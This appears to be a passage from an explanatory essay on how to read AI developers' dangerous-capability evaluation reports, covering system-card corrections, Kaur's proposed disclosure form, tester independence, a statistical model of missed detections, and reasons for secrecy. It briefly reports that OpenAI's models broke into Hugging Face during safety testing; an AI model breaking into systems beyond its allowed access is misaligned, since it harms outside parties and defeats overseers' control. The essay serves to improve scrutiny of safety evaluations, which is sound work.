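Readers should also check whether a report has changed since publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and corrected its results on a medical benchmark on September 22, after finding a mistake in the set-up. It had already added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected it to say that one test had an unlimited token budget, not a limit of 1 million tokens. Someone who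 read only the first version might have wrongly blamed a poor result on the token limit.

A card can also cover more than one model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together, but says only of Mythos 5.1 that it substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests, so readers can't assume the same of Fable 5.1.

### How often developers report the numbers

Incomplete reporting seems to be common. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one rate of harmful answers reported with both an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine described how closely related the prompts were, which readers need to know to calculate the uncertainty. Even exact counts can be unclear, as in the Claude 2 report.

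Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries, which developers would complete for each type of harm before using a null result in a safety case. Many entries correspond to steps in the reading procedure:

- The developer names the harm, the threat and the method of elicitation.
- It states whether a trial is one prompt or one whole campaign, and gives the exact number of trials and successes.
- It gives the number of answers per prompt and an adjustment for related prompts.
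- It reports how often the same search succeeds on a model known to have the capability, and how often it succeeds on an acceptable model.
- It chooses the smallest effect it wants to detect before running the test.
- It states the strongest claim that the results support.

The form has no entries for the testers' hours, skills or access, or for their reasons for stopping, so a developer could complete it after a careful statistical analysis of a weak search. To judge how hard the testers searched, a reader would need those details as well as Kaur's entries.

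Studies with human participants were also rare in 2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a trial measuring how much AI helps people with bioweapons for only one, Anthropic. It listed none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. Some of these companies might have run trials without publishing them, but readers can't use unpublished results.

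A longer report doesn't necessarily settle whether an evaluation searched hard enough. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, disputes Anthropic's interpretation of failures in research experiments. In one case, the model wasted eight hours of a 24-hour, $10,000 study. The commentary argues that a smart user would have noticed the problem and given better instructions, and that a test should measure what such a user could achieve. METR's guidelines would support this objection if the failure was easy to fix. A reader could make this argument only because Anthropic had described how the model failed.

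The same commentator, thezvi, had earlier agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with Anthropic's decision to release that model, but argued that the company's evaluation process was breaking down and wasn't on track to judge Opus 5 reliably. A reader can accept a developer's conclusion about one model and still doubt that the same process will work for the next.

### Why testers may find too little

A developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. That pressure can make the model look safer even if nobody falsifies a result. A team may investigate every surprising success but accept every failure, or stop testing when the scheduled time runs out.

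OpenAI reported that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which shows that developers do sometimes report results that go against their own interests. But that case doesn't show how often other dangers go unreported. Kaur argues that better statistics can't remove a developer's conflict of interest, and recommends that independent evaluators judge whether a test was strong enough to support the claim.

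Developers choose whether to give outside testers access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on the developers' "good side". He attributes short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. Testers who expect to need access again may be reluctant to report that their testing was inadequate.

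"Independent" can therefore describe several arrangements. Reflection commissioned tests from Gray Swan, whose data it also used in training, and summarised Irregular's findings in its own report. A reader should look for a report that the testers published themselves, as Irregular did for Astra. Ideally, the report would also state who paid, who chose the tasks, who could edit the findings and what access the testers asked for but didn't get.

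Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) provide a simple model of what happens when tests are weak in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale, from mild to severe, and the evaluation's estimate is the highest level at which a test detects the capability. In their model, tests for levels above the AI system's true capability never detect it, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

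Let y be the model's true level, y* a threshold below it, and r the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate of detection per unit on the scale. If r is constant, the chance that the evaluation misses the crossing of the threshold is

e^(−r(y − y*))

Suppose the sensitivity r is 0.5. If the model is one unit past the threshold, the evaluation has a 61% chance of missing that it has crossed. The chance of a miss falls to 37% at two units and 5% at about six. With r at 1, it falls to 5% at about three units. If capability rises by one unit a month, the chance of detection would reach 95% about six months after the crossing with r at 0.5, and about three months after with r at 1.

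A gap between easy and hard tests is worse. Suppose the tests cover levels up to 5 and above 7, but nothing in between. A model that has just reached level 7 would pass all the easy tests and fail all the hard ones, so the evaluation couldn't show that it had gone beyond 5. Beam's cyber results have a similar gap between individual tasks and complete scenarios. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, to keep progress visible and limit delays.

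Bova and colleagues identify competition between developers as one cause of these failures. It can prevent testers from building the resources they need, or prevent decision-makers from acting on good results. The model shows that a slow or weak test does more harm when capabilities are improving quickly, but it doesn't show how large any of these effects are in practice. The numbers above are invented, real dangers don't fit neatly on one scale, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests would be difficult to measure.

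### Secrecy, hazard and cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed scoring guide for a bioweapons test could help someone make the weapon. Experts left several key indicators out of the guide for Reflection's influenza trial for this reason. That was sensible, but it means the scores don't cover some of the steps that matter most.

Irregular keeps its challenges private so that later models can't learn the answers in training. The law also limits some tests, so Reflection restricted its work on child sexual abuse to text that testers could legally use.

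The search can also be dangerous. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. A developer that cuts off internet access for this reason, as AISI did in Zero Energy, should say so, because the restriction makes a null result less informative.

Cost is also an obstacle. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone had run a model. EquiStamp would also have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

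These reasons justify withholding attack instructions, test questions and some transcripts, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the number of attempts, the hours spent on the final model or the reason for stopping. Kaur argues that developers who run an evaluation already have the data for the proposed form. This is true of the counts, but measuring how often a search succeeds on models known to be dangerous or acceptable could take a lot of extra work. A developer that hasn't done that work can write "not measured" on the form.

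An invented example shows how much a developer could safely disclose: "Three virologists each spent 80 hours on the final weights, after we had fine-tuned the model to remove refusals. They tried 40 goals and reached none. Two stopped because they had no new ideas, and one ran out of time. In an earlier trial, the same team found the planted capability in six of eight models." Nobody could use this to make a weapon, but a reader could tell that the search was serious, that one tester might have found more with another week, and that the team sometimes misses a capability that is there.
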